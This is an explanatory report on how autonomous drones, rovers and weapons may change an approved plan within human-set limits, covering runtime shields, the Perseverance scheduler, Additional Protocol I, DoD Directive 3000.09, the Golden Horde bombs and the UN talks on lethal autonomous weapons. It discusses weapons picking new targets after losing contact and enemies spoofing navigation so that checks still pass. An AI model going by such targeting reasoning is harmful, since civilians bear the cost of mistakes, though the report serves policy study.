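The operator tells the drone, now at waypoint 3, to monitor waypoint 12 in the restricted zone. The planning software commands it to go to waypoint 11 and then to 12, and the shield allows both commands. The planning software then commands the drone to stay at 12, which would break the two-step rule, so the shield sends it to waypoint 15 instead.

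The shield has to enforce the rules and keep such changes to a minimum. It has only six rules, and the operator may have many unwritten preferences, so any unnecessary correction could conflict with one of them. In this example, the operator would expect the drone to leave the zone when necessary and return once it can.

After the correction, the planning software keeps issuing commands as if the drone were still at waypoint 12. When the operator asks for waypoint 13, the software commands the drone to fly straight there, but no direct path leads from 15 to 13, so the shield sends it to 14 first. If the operator then wants the drone to go back to 12, the shield has to intervene again, and the drone's actual position could continue indefinitely to differ from the one the software uses.

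Earlier shields guaranteed that each deviation would end within a fixed number of steps. Humphrey and colleagues show that no shield can always guarantee this for their drone. Their admissible shield gives the guarantee in the situations where one is possible. In the others, it chooses the corrections that could end the deviation soonest if later commands help. For example, if the drone is at 14 but the planning software has it at 13, and the operator asks it to wait at 13, the shield can fly it there so that the two positions agree again.

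A shield also has to look ahead, since it must replace a command as soon as obeying it could make a violation unavoidable. If a larger map had waypoints eleven steps from the landing site, the low-battery rule would require the shield to keep the drone away from them even with a full battery, because the low-battery signal could come at any moment and the drone could not get back in ten steps. An operator who approved the rule might not realize that it also limits where a fully charged drone can go.

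Limits can also conflict. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give an example from Singapore's driving handbooks. One advises drivers to leave a metre when passing a parked car, and another forbids them to cross a double white line. On a narrow road with such a line, a self-driving car cannot pass a badly parked car without ignoring one of these rules. Software that builds a controller from a list of rules can produce evidence that no strategy satisfies them all. A military planner would much rather learn of such a conflict before launch than have it arise during the mission.

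Wongpiromsarn and colleagues point out that these guarantees apply to a mathematical model of the vehicle and its surroundings. The shield can reliably detect that the drone has left the restricted zone only if the drone's navigation is correct. An enemy who feeds the drone a false position could keep it inside the zone while every check succeeds.

Enforcement can also create hazards. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a self-driving vehicle with three components that each worked properly. One planned the path, another braked hard if the vehicle strayed from the path near an obstacle, and a third limited how quickly the vehicle could steer at low speed, to protect the steering system. On a sharp turn from a slow start, the steering limit made the vehicle drift off its path and towards a concrete barrier. The second component then braked, and the lower speed tightened the steering limit,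 which made the turn harder. The vehicle could get stuck in the middle of an intersection, starting and stopping. The fault came from settings that happened to be wrong for the shape of the planned paths, and checking each limit separately would not have revealed it.

### The Mars rover that changes its own schedule

The fullest record of people approving limits day after day comes from NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars. The rover has few opportunities to communicate, so staff at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) send it instructions for one or more Martian days, called sols, at a time. Until October 2023, they normally sent a timetable. Since then, they have normally sent activities with limits, and a scheduler on the rover decides when to do each one.

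The timetable wasted time and energy. Staff couldn't predict exactly how long an activity would take, so they allowed plenty of time for each. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of the earlier Curiosity rover, in which activities finished more than 20% early on average. The rover then stayed awake, using energy, until the next start time. Shortening the allowances was risky, because an activity that ran over could cancel the next one and everything that depended on it.

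*Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) shows how staff write the limits. In its example, the rover may use its remote instruments at any time between 11:30 and 13:30, for an expected 53 minutes. It must heat its mast and camera first. It must start driving after it starts using those instruments, and take its next pictures after the drive. Staff can make a time window as wide as they like or shrink it to a single moment, which fixes the start time.

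The scheduler takes the activities in order of priority and finds a time for each that satisfies its limits, including its heating and energy needs. To save computing time, it never goes back to move an activity it has already placed. It runs again when the rover wakes, about once an hour while the rover is awake, and whenever an activity fails or ends much earlier or later than expected. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) reports between 5 and 55 runs per sol, averaging about 16. Between runs, a simpler program checks once a second whether it can start an activity earlier or needs to delay it.

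This is flexible timing in practice, but without the guarantee from the relay drone example. If an activity no longer fits its window, the rover drops it.

Before staff send a plan, a scheduling program on Earth that uses the same basic algorithms as the rover's scheduler produces an expected schedule. If the program leaves an activity out, staff need to know why. Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien (2020), in *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, point out that a person can usually see what is wrong when software puts an activity in the wrong place. A missing activity is harder to explain because several constraints may have kept it out together. JPL's Crosscheck tool shows the steps the scheduler took and explains the result, so staff can find out which of their limits are too tight before they send the plan.

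Staff then run the plan through a simulator built from the rover's flight software. It schedules the activities, simulates them and reschedules as the rover would. Its results can differ from what happens on Mars because it relies on predicted temperatures and battery charge.

JPL at first planned to show staff a range of possible outcomes, not just one expected schedule. In 2022, Gaines and colleagues described a method for simulating many possible days and a prototype display of the results. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues call this original idea "Simulate the Multiverse" in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (2025). Staff would have reviewed the outcomes and dealt with the bad ones before approving the plan. They now simulate only the most likely setup and respond to real problems as they come up.

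The rover's own restrictions make it easier to approve limits instead of a single schedule. Its cameras mostly need daylight, several instruments share one mast, and the arm and the mast can't always work at the same time. These restrictions and the limits staff add rule out most of the possible schedules. Without them, the 16 rescheduling runs in an average sol could produce 65,536 schedules, even if each run had just two possible results.

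Staff also refuse to let a sol branch into different outcomes. According to Hazelrig and colleagues, they will never come back after a day meant for driving to find that the rover drilled instead. The next day's planners can rely on that, even if other activities have moved. The scheduler can do a limited kind of branching by choosing among a few versions of an activity according to the energy available, but Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, lists this among the features that the mission will never switch on because they would be more trouble than they were worth.

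JPL widened the limits in stages. At first, activities could start early or late and take more or less time, but their order stayed the same. Ground software added constraints to every plan to keep the changes small while staff got used to the system. Later, the rover could reorder activities, start drives early and add optional activities if it had time and energy left. Staff could go back to the old timetable at any time, and before the change they wrote down what would make them do so, such as a run of planning shifts lasting more than eight hours.

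*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that by 25 September 2025 the scheduler had run 384 plans covering 656 sols. Under the scheduler's control, the rover had carried out 11,864 activities, driven 17.4 km and collected eight rock cores. Apart from planned interruptions, such as the weeks when the Sun blocks communication with Mars, no problem had forced staff to return to the timetable.

By early 2025, the mission had filed 159 anomaly reports since the scheduler took over. Waldram attributes 25 of them to the new system, broadly defined to include the tools on the ground. Six involved activities that failed. Staff caught far more of the problems on Earth, many in simulation, than on the rover.

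The people who built and run the system produced all of these figures, and Chien calls it "overwhelmingly successful". But the figures are specific, and the mission has kept using the system for its most valuable work. There is strong evidence that an expert team can approve limits every day and get useful, safe behaviour from a vehicle it can't supervise.

The evidence applies much less to a battlefield. The team had about 500 sols of experience with the same rover before it began testing the scheduler in earnest, and more than 150 people took its training course. The team still spends close to six hours preparing a plan for a single sol. The scheduler mostly changes when the rover does things, while a military vehicle may also have to change where it goes. The rover also has no adversary trying to make its plan fail.

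### Surprises inside the limits

Limits protect only against the hazards they cover. Perseverance has a heater on its sample-handling arm, and switching the heater on or off puts extra mechanical load on the arm. That can upset the arm's force sensors, trigger the rover's fault protection or damage the hardware. A scheduler that let the rover sleep between two arm activities could have switched the heater off and on again without breaking any limit on time, energy or temperature. The team prevented this by forcing the rover to stay awake, which Waldram describes as unnatural for the scheduler, but it could not have written such a rule for a problem it didn't know about.

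The shield example has a similar gap. The drone must leave the restricted zone within two time steps, but none of the six rules directly limits how often it may go back. It could repeatedly spend two steps inside and one outside, which would put it in the zone for 20 of every 30 steps. An operator who wanted frequent looks at waypoint 12 might be happy with that, but one who was worried about the total time an enemy could see the drone would also need to limit its total time in the zone. The rule about the adversary's path comes closer to this, since it counts visits over a period.

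Even if the limits cover everything that matters, the operator may misjudge what the vehicle will do within them. Someone who approves a window from 14:00 to 15:00 probably imagines a time near the middle. Hazelrig and colleagues train the rover's users to expect that nine times out of ten their activities will start as early as the limits allow, even if this wastes energy. Users had assumed the scheduler would make a smarter choice. JPL responded by changing their expectations and giving them a tool that chooses more efficient windows before they send the plan.

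Software that looks for the fastest or cheapest plan will often choose one at the edge of its limits, so a preview that shows only a typical plan is a poor guide. Suppose an operator lets a convoy cross a town between 14:00 and 15:00, and the local school closes at 14:00. A preview of a 14:30 crossing looks fine, but software that always takes the earliest time will send the convoy through at 14:00, when children are in the street. The preview should at least show the earliest and latest times, the furthest the vehicle could go from the expected route, and the tasks it might drop.

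Reaching several limits at once can be worse than reaching any one of them alone. An operator might accept a ten-minute delay, a detour through the woods, and a drop in battery charge to 30% without realizing that together they allow a vehicle to arrive late, through the woods, with too little charge to get home. Checking every combination brings back the problem of too many branches. A limit on the result, such as enough charge to return from wherever the vehicle is, is easier to understand and harder to satisfy by accident.

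The rover has also obeyed a limit in a way that used up energy staff had saved for science. Its scheduler must not charge the battery beyond 99.999%. The battery charges while the rover sleeps, so the scheduler keeps the computer on to avoid overcharging. According to Waldram, this drains the battery further than releasing the extra energy as heat would.

Some surprises have been pleasant. Staff can mark an activity as optional, which leaves it out of the energy check on Earth, and the rover does it only if it has enough energy. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that the rover completed 96% of these activities. The energy forecast on Earth was so cautious that the rover usually had enough energy even for activities that didn't fit the forecast. One scientist was delighted when the rover filmed dust devils two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for seeing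 them.

A two-hour change is harmless when only scientists are waiting and they will see the film the next day, but not when soldiers are waiting at a handover point. Limits may also expire during the mission, as the altitude setting did on the flight that crashed near Nogales.

An enemy can exploit limits too, especially if they stay the same from one mission to the next. Soldiers who have watched a supply vehicle for a few weeks may notice that it never goes more than 500 metres from the road and always turns back after a 20-minute delay. They can then block the road where only one detour falls within 500 metres, and wait along that detour. The operator could vary the limits between missions or widen them, but would have to check each change before approving it.

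## When the change affects a target or the use of force

An operator can set limits on place, time and risk for an armed vehicle, just as they can for a supply vehicle. But approving an attack also involves legal judgements about what the vehicle will hit. If the target, place or time changes, those judgements may no longer hold, even if the vehicle has stayed within every limit.

In the earlier comparison, replacing a drone's six waypoints left the approved attack largely unchanged, but switching from the radar at site A to the one at site B led to an attack that nobody had assessed.

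### What the legal judgements were about

The laws of war (international humanitarian law) require people planning an attack to check that the target is a military objective and to take feasible precautions to spare civilians. They must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out these rules. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A building can therefore become or stop being a lawful target within hours.

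Suppose an operator approves an attack on a missile launcher in an empty quarry between 14:00 and 14:30. Before the drone arrives, the launcher drives 4 km into a town, and the drone follows it. The target is the same and is still a military objective, but the operator only weighed the harm of an explosion in the quarry. If the launcher stays put and the drone arrives at 17:00, there may be people in the quarry whom the operator had no reason to expect. If the drone attacks a second launcher instead, the operator's judgement doesn't apply to it, even if the two launchers are identical.

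Some judgements about a target's status stay valid longer than others. A missile launcher is a military objective by nature, while a school that soldiers use as a headquarters is one only because of that use, and may stop being one when they leave. ICRC (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross's working paper for the UN talks, recommends restricting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature and banning systems designed or used to target people directly. Restricting weapons to those objectives would remove many of the cases in which a target loses its status while a weapon is on its way, but it wouldn't help with the launcher in the town.

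A changed route can also matter, because it changes the time or direction of the attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that a civilian vehicle drives into the quarry once an hour on average, at random moments. The chance that at least one arrives within *t* minutes of the operator's last look is

chance = 1 − e^(−t/60)

The chance that the operator's information is out of date is 15% after 10 minutes and 39% after 30 minutes, so a detour that adds 20 minutes can more than double it. The new route might also bring the drone in from the other side, so that a bomb that overshoots would land on a farm. If neither the time nor the direction of the attack changes much, the legal judgements usually still hold.

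### Cancelling an attack when nobody is in contact

Article 57 of the protocol requires a party to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military objective or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it, and Türkiye isn't a party. But the ICRC's study of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, includes a similar duty to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend such an attack.

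Other parts of the article give duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but the sentence on cancelling doesn't specify who must cancel. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol applies that duty to planners too, but primarily to the people carrying out the attack. This made sense when those people could see the target, since a pilot who saw a bus on the bridge could hold fire.

While an armed drone is out of contact, its operator can't cancel an attack, even after seeing the bus through another aircraft's camera. The drone's own camera may also record the bus without anyone seeing the picture, and it is then unclear whether the bus has "become apparent" to anyone.

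The drone's software could break off the attack, but it can't have a legal duty to do so. The expert group at the UN talks provisionally agreed on this point. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), its December draft, states that the law places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". If the software breaks off the attack, it is carrying out a decision somebody made when writing or loading its instructions. So the duty has to fall mainly on the people who act before launch. They can give the drone conditions for aborting, such as a moving vehicle within 100 metres of the target, or require it to abort unless an operator confirms the attack in the last minute. They can also keep the interval between the last human look and the attack short enough that little is likely to change.

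All three options have drawbacks. Software can detect a vehicle, but it would have difficulty recognizing that the soldiers in a building are surrendering. If a rule requires confirmation, an enemy can defeat it by jamming the radio. A short interval rules out long searches, which are one of the main reasons for using an autonomous weapon.

Armies have long used weapons that nobody can recall. A shell can't turn back when a bus appears, yet nobody thinks that Article 57 forbids artillery. Defenders of autonomous weapons can fairly point this out, but a shell lands within a minute or two, at a place that somebody chose. The ICRC, as quoted in AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), contrasts a bullet's predictable path with autonomous weapons that can be "unpredictable". A weapon that circles for an hour before choosing what to hit has more opportunity to go wrong.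 It may also be better able to stop than a shell, because a drone can suspend an attack by circling. Since the law requires feasible precautions, a weapon that can carry a camera and an abort rule may have to carry them.

### How the U.S. directive limits an engagement

The most detailed public policy on this is the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose current public version dates from 2023. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further operator intervention once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. It excludes unarmed platforms, so it wouldn't apply to the fictional evacuation vehicle. In the invented mission where an armed escort and an unarmed scout swapped roles, it would apply only to the escort.

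Under the directive, testing must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete engagements within a timeframe, a geographic area and other relevant constraints, "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that can't do this must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". Suppose a drone has permission to attack in a 2 km square until 14:30, but a detour means it can't strike before 14:34. It has to break off or get an answer from its operator, and if the radio is down, it can only break off.

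That is a clearer instruction than the evacuation commander's "notify", but it leaves gaps. The limits apply to an engagement, which the directive doesn't define. If a drone spends 40 minutes searching and one minute attacking, reviewers could disagree about whether the search counts towards the timeframe. As with the village that nobody had listed, a weapon can follow intentions only if someone has entered them as limits its software can check. Finally, the directive doesn't specify what an armed drone should do after it breaks off, when it still has to fly home or land somewhere with its explosives aboard.

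The table compares the Department of Defense's original directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), with the 2023 version.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Timeframe | Timeframe, area and other relevant constraints |
| If the weapon can't keep to them | Terminate, or "seek" operator input before continuing | Terminate, or "obtain" operator input before continuing |
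| What testing must do | "Ensure" that the weapon behaves this way | Give "sufficient confidence" that it will |
| "Specific target group" | No definition | A discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks |
| Degraded or lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not pick new targets | No equivalent clause |

The added area limit would matter for the launcher that drove into a town. A drone that caught up with the launcher by 14:30 would have met the 2012 time limit, but under the 2023 version it would also have to be inside the area that the commander and operator intended. "Obtain" is also stricter than "seek". A weapon that asks for input and gets no reply has sought it but not obtained it, though the rest of the 2012 sentence suggests that it should still wait. The change from "ensure" to "sufficient confidence" loosens the requirement, but it is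 more realistic, since no amount of testing can guarantee how a weapon will behave in battle.

### What happened to the lost-communications clause

The 2012 directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to make sure that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapon would not select and engage targets that an authorized human operator had not already selected. A drone that lost contact with its operator could continue towards its approved target but not switch to another.

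That clause doesn't appear in the 2023 version, but the definitions preserve much of its effect. A semi-autonomous weapon is still one "intended to only engage" targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A weapon with a mode meant to choose new targets after losing its link counts as autonomous and, unless an exception applies, needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Under the old version, too, a weapon outside the clause's terms could go to senior officials for approval.

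The 2023 directive dropped the 2012 clause that directly required designers to account for a lost link. It still defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what the weapon is "intended" to do. If a fault made a drone pick and attack a new target whenever its radio failed, its designers would plainly have broken the 2012 clause. Under the 2023 version, the drone would still count as semi-autonomous, because nobody intended this, and the attack would be an "unintended engagement", which designers must make unlikely. They must also still reduce the probability and consequences of failures, including those caused by jamming. But the specific requirement for lost links was useful, given the trouble with lost-link rules at Nogales and Patuxent River.

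The 2023 version also widened an exception to the senior review. Both versions exempt certain operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms and installations against attacks that leave little time to respond. The 2023 version adds weapons defending deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, provided the targets are equipment and not people. An armed escort protecting an uncrewed convoy could qualify. But the operator of an operator-supervised weapon must, by definition, be able to intervene and stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, which is impossible when the link is down. So the exception should not cover an escort meant to keep choosing targets while out of contact, although the directive doesn't say this explicitly.

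Officials can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver provision doesn't cover the general policy that engagements must stay within a timeframe and area. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the department must now notify Congress of any waiver. It also notes that U.S. policy doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to a common misunderstanding.

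### When the approved target breaks up

The examples in the 2023 definition of a specific target group are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels. A type of tank doesn't count, so an operator can select "those six tanks by the river" for a semi-autonomous weapon, but not "any tank of this model".

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* tests the definition with a case in which the plan changes on the way. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is uncertain whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

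The answer depends partly on whether the drones can tell these tanks from others. If they tracked each tank as it left the formation, they would be attacking objects that a person selected. If they lost sight of the tanks and searched the area for anything similar, they would be attacking a type of object, which the definition excludes. A tank found this way might belong to another unit or be a wreck with civilians sheltering beside it. A preview showing six tanks in a formation would not show this difference, so the operator would also need to see what the drones will do if the group breaks up.

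The directive may soon change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to review and update it. The government had not published a new version by late September, according to 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of reporting by the Washington Post and others. The public therefore could not yet tell whether the clause on time and area would survive. The department must tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days and explain it, so some members of Congress may learn of the revision before the public does.

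### Bombs that reassign their own targets

In 2020 and 2021, the U.S. Air Force tested weapons that could change targets in flight. In this programme, called Golden Horde, the Air Force Research Laboratory modified the small diameter bomb, a guided bomb, so that several could exchange data by radio and divide up targets. According to the laboratory, the bombs chose from a set of preplanned behaviours and could not break the rules of engagement that a mission planner had loaded.

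In the first test, on 15 December 2020, an F-16 fighter released two of the bombs, which made contact with each other and detected a GPS jammer. The jammer wasn't the highest-priority target under their preloaded rules, so the bombs worked together to identify the two targets that were. But somebody had loaded the wrong software, and the new instructions never reached the bombs' navigation systems. Both bombs hit the fallback locations that planners had stored for such a failure.

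The laboratory presented the test as a success for the radio links and the bombs' cooperation, and said it understood the fault. As the developer, it had an interest in a favourable account, but it reported that the bombs missed the targets they had chosen. The test also shows that a weapon can choose one target and then fly somewhere else. An operator who received only the bombs' messages would have expected them to hit the priority targets. The fallback locations worked as a contingency rule should, since people had picked them in advance.

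The laboratory flew four bombs in February 2021 and six that May. In the May test, a ground station sent the bombs a new target while they were in the air. The bombs changed course as they would have if they had reassigned themselves, but this time the choice came from outside the weapons. A log of only the bombs' paths and impacts wouldn't show where the choice was made.

Whether reassignment produces a new target in the legal sense depends on what the planner loaded. Suppose the rules list four radars at known positions, and lawyers have assessed each one. There are 24 ways to assign four identical bombs, one to each radar, but the lawyers need to make only four assessments because it doesn't matter which bomb hits which radar. If any number of bombs can go to any radar, there are 256 ways. The lawyers then need up to 16 assessments, covering one to four bombs on each radar, because a second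 bomb may cause civilian harm that the first would not. Limiting each radar to one bomb is a simple way to keep the earlier assessments valid.

If the bombs are instead programmed under rules to attack any jammer they detect, nobody has assessed the particular jammer, which might be in a field or on a hospital roof. Under the 2023 directive, a weapon that chooses among such objects is autonomous, however strict its rules are. The laboratory's phrase "rules of engagement" could describe either arrangement, so it doesn't show how much of the choice people made.

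### What the UN expert group agreed

States have discussed these weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. An expert group had three years, ending in September 2026, to draft elements of a possible instrument.

The group's December 2025 draft asked states to ensure that, after activation, a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention", including through machine learning during the mission. It also proposed limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements. On 1 September 2026, Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, urged states to keep a similar paragraph. Its *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) summarises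 that paragraph as allowing only a human to change the system's target and mission parameters.

The word "significantly" would leave the weapon's designer to decide much of what counts as a significant change. A planner that moves an attack by 200 metres might treat the change as insignificant even though the new position is next to a school. In a revised draft on 3 September, the group's chair used the word "material" throughout because words like "substantially" had "a certain level of unhelpful ambiguity", according to the unofficial transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). "Material" is clearer only if somebody defines what a change has to be material to. If the test is whether the change could affect the legal judgement behind the attack, the 200-metre move would count.

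The group adopted its final report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September. During the last day, the text included a paragraph on mission parameters. Türkiye then stated for the record that it didn't rule out autonomous functions within parameters "previously authorized by a human being, including for self-protection and navigation", according to an unofficial United Nations transcript. Navigation covers the detours and new waypoints that most departures involve. Self-protection is more troubling for an armed vehicle, because it could mean shooting at whatever appears to threaten it.

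The agreed text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced its adoption, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text affirms the need for human control and judgement to comply with international law, and restricts systems that can't comply. References to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability and ethical considerations were removed. The paragraph on mission parameters isn't among the cuts listed, so it probably survived in some form, but the article doesn't give its wording.

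According to 凤凰网, the states also removed a provision for humans to review AI-identified targets before an attack. This cut matters most for a weapon that changes its target, because the provision would have required a person to review the new one. The site, summarizing the Washington Post's reporting, attributes the cuts to U.S. and Russian diplomats in a closed meeting on the last day and notes that several of the deleted provisions resemble parts of the Pentagon's own directive. These claims come from three unnamed people and documents that the Post had seen. Human Rights Watch also names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text.

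The chair also recorded how the group understood "a specific group of targets", a phrase in the text's description of these weapons. It means a group that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name only a category and the system decides which objects within it to attack, the system counts as an autonomous weapon. This is very close to the Pentagon's definition and would treat the scattered tanks similarly. According to another United Nations transcript, one delegation objected to adding the moment of engagement to the description, arguing that the essential question was who determines the target. But a person who selects a target at noon for an attack at midnight does not know what the circumstances will be when the weapon attacks, and Article 57 is about those circumstances.

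### The November conference

The convention's Review Conference in Geneva ended early on Saturday 21 November 2026. Before it, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the convention's parties, a majority.

The conference instead agreed to two more years of work. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording weakened overnight. At about 2:00, the text proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions was gone, after Russia reportedly objected to both. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty,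 and his account of the closed meeting relies partly on what delegates told him.

The new instrument has no settled legal force. The expert group can recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a legally binding instrument was still possible. Until states agree on one, no new international rule governs when a weapon may change its target, and existing law, including Article 57, still applies.

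The United States avoids the word "control" and refers instead to human judgement, which the Congressional Research Service explains as broader involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. The appropriate level of judgement can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions within one weapon. In a 2018 paper, the United States also argued that automated identification and tracking could hit military targets more accurately and with less risk to civilians. On this view, a rigid rule about new targets could lead to worse attacks. This can be true where the area contains only enemy equipment, such as open sea with a hostile fleet, but it is harder to defend in a town.

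Anews reports that the ICRC wants a binding instrument to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target humans, and to allow the rest with restrictions. Under such rules, a change of target would be much less of a problem, because the weapon could attack only a narrow class of objects. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

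Campaigners think the delay itself does harm. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the outcome a "watered-down mandate", according to AP, and its director told reporters that armies are already using these weapons. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had described the conference as an "inflection point" for turning common understandings into action. The coalition's strongest evidence is the number of states that agree. But most states could agree to negotiate without having settled what a weapon should do when its approved target disappears, which a treaty would have to specify.

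### Whether a new target needs a new approval

The argument for requiring a person to approve every new target is that a person has to make the legal judgements about it. The operator who approved site A made those judgements only for site A, and software that matches an image to a list of radars doesn't make them for site B. An operator who had to look at site B might also notice something that no rule mentions, as a pilot might notice that a targeted tank is on fire and its crew are climbing out.

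Supporters of more autonomy reply that people can make the judgements in advance, and the list of four radars shows that this is sometimes true. A switch from one assessed radar to another within the approved time doesn't need a new approval if each assessment covers the weapon that arrives. Supporters also point out that jamming would stop any weapon that had to wait for a new approval. The Russian V2U drone, which Just Security describes as reportedly able to select and engage targets without an operator, already works where jamming cuts the link.

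Approving a list of targets in advance works because someone has looked at every item on it. When someone approves a type of target instead, such as any launcher in a 10 km square, nobody assesses each launcher, and the only checks are the limits the planner has set. The planner can reduce the risk by choosing a place with no civilians and a short time window, and for some weapons and places that may be enough. Where it isn't, the weapon should wait for a person to approve the specific target and break off if no answer comes, even though some launchers will escape as a result.

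A middle course is for the software to change its route towards the second launcher without asking, but leave the decision to fire to the operator. The drone would start sending pictures of the launcher, and the operator would have the flight time to examine it and its surroundings. If the link failed, the drone would have used some fuel and perhaps revealed itself, but it wouldn't have attacked anything that a person did not choose. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, worked similarly, since a person selected the target and the drone could keep pursuing it after losing its link.

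## Showing the operator that the plan has changed

When a drone flies towards a newly found launcher and leaves the decision to fire to its operator, this is safe only if the operator realises that the launcher isn't the approved target. Operators also need to know about less dangerous changes. If they don't know that a supply vehicle has taken another road, they can't object, send help to the right place or warn the soldiers waiting for it. So the vehicle has to report the change, and the display has to present it so that a busy operator will notice and understand it.

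### What a notice should contain

In the fictional evacuation, the message about the fallen tree gave the extra travel time, a warning about mechanical reliability and news of the casualty. To use it, the commander would have had to remember that the limit was 5%, work out whether the 7% included the time lost to dust, and guess whether the vehicle was waiting for an answer.

Suppose the vehicle left at 14:00 and was due at 15:00. A fuller notice might contain the following.

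| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| What changed | The vehicle will leave the track at the tree and rejoin it 2 km further on |
| Why | A fallen tree blocks the track (picture attached) |
| Effect on the expected result | Arrival at 15:06 instead of 15:00, including nearly 2 minutes already lost to dust; better cover; higher risk of breakdown |
| Approved limits | Outside: about 10% extra travel time, against a limit of 5% |
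| Answer needed | Yes, by 14:25; without one, the vehicle will take the detour |

The operator needs to know why the vehicle changed its route, because the same detour can call for different responses. If an enemy felled the tree blocking the road, the commander may want the vehicle to turn back, since the detour could lead into an ambush. The vehicle must also report the effect of its changes relative to the approved plan. If it was already 2 minutes late and a new detour adds 4, reporting only the 4 would leave the operator unaware that it is now 6 minutes late.

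The line about limits covers only the limits that somebody entered. The drone that avoided an air-defence launcher by flying low over a village would correctly report that it was within its limits. The operator would realise something was wrong only by seeing the new route on a map, with the village under it.

The last line gives the time the operator has to respond and what will happen if they do nothing. Whether the vehicle should go ahead or wait depends on the order it received, but the operator needs to know which it will do. Other people may need only part of the notice. Soldiers at a handover point need the new arrival time, but not the breakdown risk or the percentage.

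A notice like this also takes little bandwidth. The developers of the underwater vehicle described earlier expected it to send a whole new plan only over a good connection, but a few numbers can get through a poor one. If the operator approved ten numbered detours before launch, the vehicle can send "detour 4" and the console can draw the route from its own copy.

### How easily operators miss a change

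An operator can miss a change even when it happens on their screen, which psychologists call change blindness. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, measured it in a simulated reconnaissance mission. Sixteen people aged 18 to 26 supervised one drone and one ground vehicle. In each five-minute mission, they identified 10 or 20 targets that the drone found, answered radio messages, and dealt with seven stops by the ground vehicle, some of which required a new route around an obstacle.

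Eight times in each mission, a target that participants had already identified moved two squares on the map. They knew this might happen and only had to press the space bar when they saw it. They noticed 35% of the moves that happened while they were working with the drone, but only 13% of those that happened when the ground vehicle stopped and its status bar flashed for attention. The flash came with a job to do, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. But real notices usually come with a job too, and an operator dealing with one vehicle's notice can easily miss another vehicle changing course.

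Having more to do also made people worse at noticing. Without a flashing status bar, they saw 42% of the moves when they had 10 drone targets to identify and 28% when they had 20.

In a second experiment, with another 16 people, software took over identifying the targets halfway through some missions. In the second half, people without this help noticed 23% of the moves. Those who always received it noticed 43%, and those who received it only if they had missed more than half of the earlier moves noticed 58%. Workload ratings were also lower with help, at 33 and 24 out of 100 respectively, compared with 43 without it. Parasuraman and colleagues conclude that help works better when it responds to the operator's performance.

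The experiment gives only weak support for that last step. Participants did so badly in the first half that the software switched on in 60 of the 64 missions where it was optional, at the same point as in the missions where it was automatic. The two groups of missions were therefore almost identical, and something other than the choice of when to help probably explains much of the gap. The experiment gives much stronger support for the finding that people notice more when software takes over another task.

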